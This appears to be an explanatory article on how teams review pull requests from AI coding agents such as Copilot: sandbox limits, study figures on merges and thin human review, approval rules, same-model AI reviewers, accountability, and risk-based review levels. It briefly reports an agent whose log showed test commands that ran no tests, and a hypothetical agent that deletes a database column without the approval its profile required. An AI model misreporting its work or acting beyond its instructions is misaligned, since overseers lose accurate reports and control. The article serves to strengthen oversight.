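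If an agent can't act outside its own branch, the pull request shows nearly everything it does that could affect other people. Copilot cloud agent comes close to this. According to GitHub, as of June 2026 it can push to only one branch, it can't run Git commands directly, and a firewall restricts its internet access. But the reviewer is then relying on the sandbox and the agent's limited credentials. If the team gives the same agent an MCP server that can write to a customer database, the pull request won't show what the agent changes there, and the reviewer can't tell from it that anything is missing.

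The session log fills part of the gap. GitHub links to it from each of the agent's commit messages, so a reviewer can check what the agent ran. A log can also reveal work that wasn't done, as in the pyflow experiment, where the test commands ran no tests. But one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the reviewer reads about them too late to prevent their effects. A team could have a script pick out the calls to outside services, so that the reviewer at least sees those.

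### What reviewers can tell from a pull request

Much of the evidence on how maintainers review agents' changes comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues studied 33,596 of these pull requests, from projects with more than 100 stars (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 2026). Maintainers merged 71% of them. The merge rate was highest for documentation (84%) and lowest for performance work (55%), with bug fixes at 64%.

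The researchers then randomly sampled 600 pull requests that maintainers had not merged. They could still open 562 of these, and recorded one main reason each was not merged.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other, such as the wrong branch or a licence problem | 35 |

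Reviewers rejected the code itself as wrong or incomplete in only 34 cases, about 6%. Nobody has to read code closely to reject a duplicate, and software caught the failed tests. Some duplicates may also have contained bad code but aren't included in that count, because each pull request was given only one main reason for rejection. Still, the figures are better evidence of how projects handle agents' work than of how well people find its faults. They also exclude the faults reviewers missed, because maintainers merged those changes.

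*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of the same data and also found that many rejections had little to do with bad code. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason.

They also examined 364 merged pull requests. In 79%, no reviewer had visibly asked for a change or made one. In 15%, a reviewer either corrected the code or gave feedback that the agent acted on. These changes often added missing tests or made the code follow a local convention.

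The 79% could mean that the agents' work was sound and reviewers could see that it was. It is equally consistent with people merging code they hadn't read, because a reviewer who reads carefully and has nothing to add leaves the same public record as one who doesn't read at all.

Voria and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues that found more correction, with agents' pull requests needing substantial revision to meet project conventions. The mix of agents in each study may explain some of the difference. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, reviewers visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex.

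Reviewers can usually spot a broken convention in the changed lines, but they can't see a dependency in another repository there. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) identifies seven reasons for rejection that occurred only with agents' work. One was that the agent couldn't reach information it needed, such as private data or a separate repository. A human reviewer may have that information, like the colleague who knew that the finance team's reports depended on a database column. This is the best reason to keep people in the process, but the reviewer has to know the code's context, because someone who sees only the changed lines lacks much the same information as the agent.

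How well reviewers can judge a change also depends on the material that comes with it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents wanted AI-written pull requests to come with a limited scope, reasons specific to the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions and someone who would maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject such pull requests on principle. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they have many pull requests to review.

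An agent can write a polished description and a set of tests for a change that nobody on the team understands. The requester should therefore explain in her own words why the change is right. If she can't, the reviewer learns before reading any code that she doesn't understand the change.

### Whether reviewers have time

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their level in early 2025.

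That figure is based on the 564 developers with at least three active months and includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The study's main estimate of the gain linked to AI use is smaller, about 1.46 times. But for reviewers, the total is what matters, whatever caused it.

| Share of all pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
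| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

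After adjusting for size, the researchers found that AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. But by the end of the study period, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its label for AI-written work, so reviewers had few others to review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of those without it, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it. Human comments per line of code fell for every type of pull request.

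Public projects show even less review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of the agents' pull requests in popular AIDev projects, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. They caution that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that combined human and AI work had no outside review or comment. Such work went through faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people with little ownership of the code than when it came from core members, although a team would, if anything, want to check the former more closely.

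### What flat revert rates show

A manager at the company in He and colleagues' study could reply that reviewers had enough time, because the extra work was merged and little of it was later undone. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after she started using AI. The researchers also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%.

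If thinner review had let through many changes that broke things immediately, developers would probably have reverted more of them. The revert rate stayed flat, which is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a pull request and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Once other work depends on the change, a developer may well repair it instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew by 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they lacked the data to link fixes to particular files.

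The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays steady. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, even though the share of changes reverted did not rise. The rate also gives a badly coloured button the same weight as a leaked password. A deleted database column may not count at all, since reverting the code doesn't bring back the data.

The share of silent approvals held steady at about half, while reviews with comments, which were the most likely to have found something, became rarer. If silent approvals had disappeared instead, it would be easy to believe that much of the earlier review was unnecessary and that the company lost little by doing without it. Review also spreads knowledge of the code, and a team may not notice it has lost that knowledge until something breaks that nobody understands.

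### Who may approve, and when the tests run

GitHub's refusal to count the requester's approval is one of several such rules. Its documentation from June to September 2026 gives this picture:

| Reviewer of a pull request from Copilot cloud agent | Does the approval count towards the required number? |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | No; it can't approve or merge |
| The person who requested the work | No |
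| The creator of an automation that started the work | No |
| Another authorised reviewer | Yes |
| Copilot code review, a separate reviewing agent | Unclear |

A recent change makes the last row unclear. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required approvals since 1 September. The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval.

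Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Neither announcement explains whether Copilot's approval can count towards the required approvals on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, and the repository requires only one approval, the person who requested the change could merge it without anyone else having read it. GitHub's June documentation requires a human review before the merge, but it predates the new feature. An administrator can check the current behaviour in a test repository. Until then, requiring two approvals should keep at least one other person involved.

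Excluding the requester from approval is sensible. She can judge whether the agent did what she asked, but she is badly placed to notice that she asked for the wrong thing. She is also excluded if she runs an agent on her own machine and opens the pull request under her own name, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests.

The exclusion covers the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. A colleague who then directs the agent through five rounds of comments has also shaped the code, but GitHub doesn't list her among the people it excludes. Such steering is probably common. Rahman and colleagues summarise Duma's study as finding that people who take part in these reviews are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. For a risky change, the final approval should come from someone who hasn't given the agent instructions.

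Copilot may run a project's tests while it works. Before Copilot finishes, GitHub by default scans Copilot's code for security flaws, vulnerable dependencies and exposed secrets, and runs Copilot code review on it. By default, the repository's own workflows run only after a person approves them.

Because of the wait, a person must decide whether the code is safe to run before knowing whether it passes the project's checks. GitHub advises particular care with edits to `.github/workflows`, the folder that contains the workflow definitions. A setting announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) skips the wait. A team could reasonably use it where the workflows have neither secrets nor write access to the repository. Even then, a pass covers only what the tests check, and the agent may have written some of the tests.

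### A reviewer that shares the author's model

Teams short of reviewers often have an agent review the change first. Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. The reviewing agent may often run on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, with a different persona, such as "you are a sceptical security engineer".

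The second agent has some value because it can start without the author's reasoning in its context, so it isn't continuing from a decision it has already made. Its profile can also include a checklist that the author didn't have. For example, an instruction to look for database queries built from user input directs its attention to them. The persona studies give little reason to expect much from the job title itself.

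A persona can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model treats a cache's expiry times as seconds when they are in milliseconds, it may make that mistake as author and accept it as reviewer. The author and reviewer agents may also load the same AGENTS.md, so an outdated rule can mislead both.

Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a GitHub post of 30 November that explains why several reviews can be better than one. If a single review has a 60% chance of finding a particular bug, the chance that at least one of two independent reviews finds it is 84% (1 − 0.4²). With three, the chance is 94%.

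This calculation assumes that missing a bug in one review doesn't make missing it in the next more likely. At the other extreme, a model that always finds the same six bugs out of ten would find 60% of them whether it ran one review or ten. Real models fall between these extremes. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run, and found that some bugs remain hard for a given model however many times it reviews the code.

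Reviewing with a second model catches somewhat more critical bugs. On GitHub's benchmark, at a cost of $3 per pull request, the best single-model arrangement found 61.3% of them, while a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found 66.2%, still missing about a third.

These figures come from GitHub, which sells the service, and compare sets of reviewers with each other. GitHub did not report whether a reviewer misses more problems when it uses the same model as the code's author.

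In live use, GitHub's cheapest review level runs four reviewers on one model, finds an estimated 57% of real issues and has a median cost of $0.19. The most thorough level runs eight reviewers on three models and finds an estimated 67%, for $7.90. Both percentages are probably too high, because GitHub estimates them from issues that other agents or people found, which leaves out any that everyone missed.

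The cheapest level also discards findings that too few of its four reviewers report. This removes false alarms, but the reviewers are copies of one model and can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Human colleagues are not fully independent either, especially if they trained each other.

A review by the same model that wrote the change is worth running before a person looks at the code, because the review is cheap and finds real bugs. It shouldn't replace an independent approval.

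### Who answers for a bad change

A company's platform team writes a database profile that tells the agent to remove columns no code in the repository uses. A developer on the sales team assigns the agent an issue asking for a faster customer table. The billing team owns that table, and one of its members approves the pull request. At the end of the month the finance reports fail, because the agent removed a column they needed.

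The billing team should lead the repair because it owns the code and knows it best, but that doesn't establish who made the mistake. The platform team chose the rule and the agent's permissions, the developer chose the agent and described the task, and the billing reviewer accepted the result.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Profile version | Whether the rule about unused columns was in force, and who had approved it |
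| Requester and the text of the request | Who started the task, and what she asked for |
| Session log | What the agent read and ran, and whether this matched the profile and the request |
| Review history | Who approved which version of the change, and what warnings they had seen |

If the log shows that the agent applied the profile's rule, the platform team should answer for that rule, because the developer could hardly have been expected to check every line of a profile she didn't write. If her issue told the agent to drop the column, she should answer for the request. If the pull request's description mentioned the deletion, the billing reviewer could have stopped it and shares the responsibility.

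Responsibility is hardest to assign when a profile told the agent to ask before removing anything and the agent didn't ask, because nobody wrote a bad instruction. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, no agent left a critical step to a human without being prompted, so the platform team had reason to know that the instruction wasn't enough. The team should be held responsible for letting the agent delete columns without a required approval.

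GitHub records much of this evidence. It lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author. A signature confirms that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since. As of June 2026, generated release notes also name the requester, in the form "by @monalisa with @copilot" (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

None of these credits identifies the team that wrote the profile. A script could add the profile's name and version to each pull request's description, so that an investigator wouldn't have to reconstruct them months later. The team should also keep the session logs for risky changes, particularly from tools that delete old transcripts. The tool calls in those logs are better evidence than the agent's explanations, which may not reflect why it acted.

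Automations complicate the record further, because GitHub attributes their work to the person who created them. A nightly task may still carry the name of someone who has moved to another department, so each automation needs a current owner. When the platform team publishes a profile, the teams should agree on who is responsible for what, before a dispute arises.

### Review levels based on harm and reversibility

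He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. At the company they studied, about half of all pull requests would have had to skip human review to bring the load per reviewer back to its old level. A team can choose which ones skip it by asking how much harm a change could do and whether reverting it would undo the harm.

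| Level | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Little harm, easy to undo | Spelling corrections in documentation; code comments | Automated checks and an AI reviewer; a person reads a sample each week |
| 2. Moderate harm, easy to undo | An ordinary feature or bug fix with tests | An AI review, then one person other than the requester |
| 3. Serious harm, mostly reversible | A library that many services use; build workflows without secrets | A code owner who hasn't directed the agent, with the session log; an AI reviewer on a different model |
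| 4. Serious harm, hard to undo | Deleting data; publishing a package; changing login code or an agent's access | Two people, including a code owner, before the change takes effect; a tested backup or gradual release where possible |

Login code belongs at the highest level because a fault in it can leak data before anyone notices. Reverting one line may fix the fault, but it won't recover the leaked data.

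GitHub's file-path setting for Copilot approvals could implement the first level, but a file's path is only a rough guide to how much harm a change could do. In the earlier example, the `tests` folder contained a script that cleaned up a live customer database, even though test code looks like a safe place to start. The weekly sample is meant to catch such mistakes. If it turns up a serious fault, the team should move the affected folder to a higher level.

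A script can assign each pull request the level of its riskiest changed file. Reviewers should be able to raise the level, and the agent should have no way to lower it. If a pull request combines a spelling correction with a database change, the requester can split it so that the correction doesn't have to wait for two people.

At level 4, reviewers must approve an action before it happens, which may be before the pull request. If the agent can propose a column deletion but not apply it, reviewers can examine its script and a list of the affected data before anyone runs the script.
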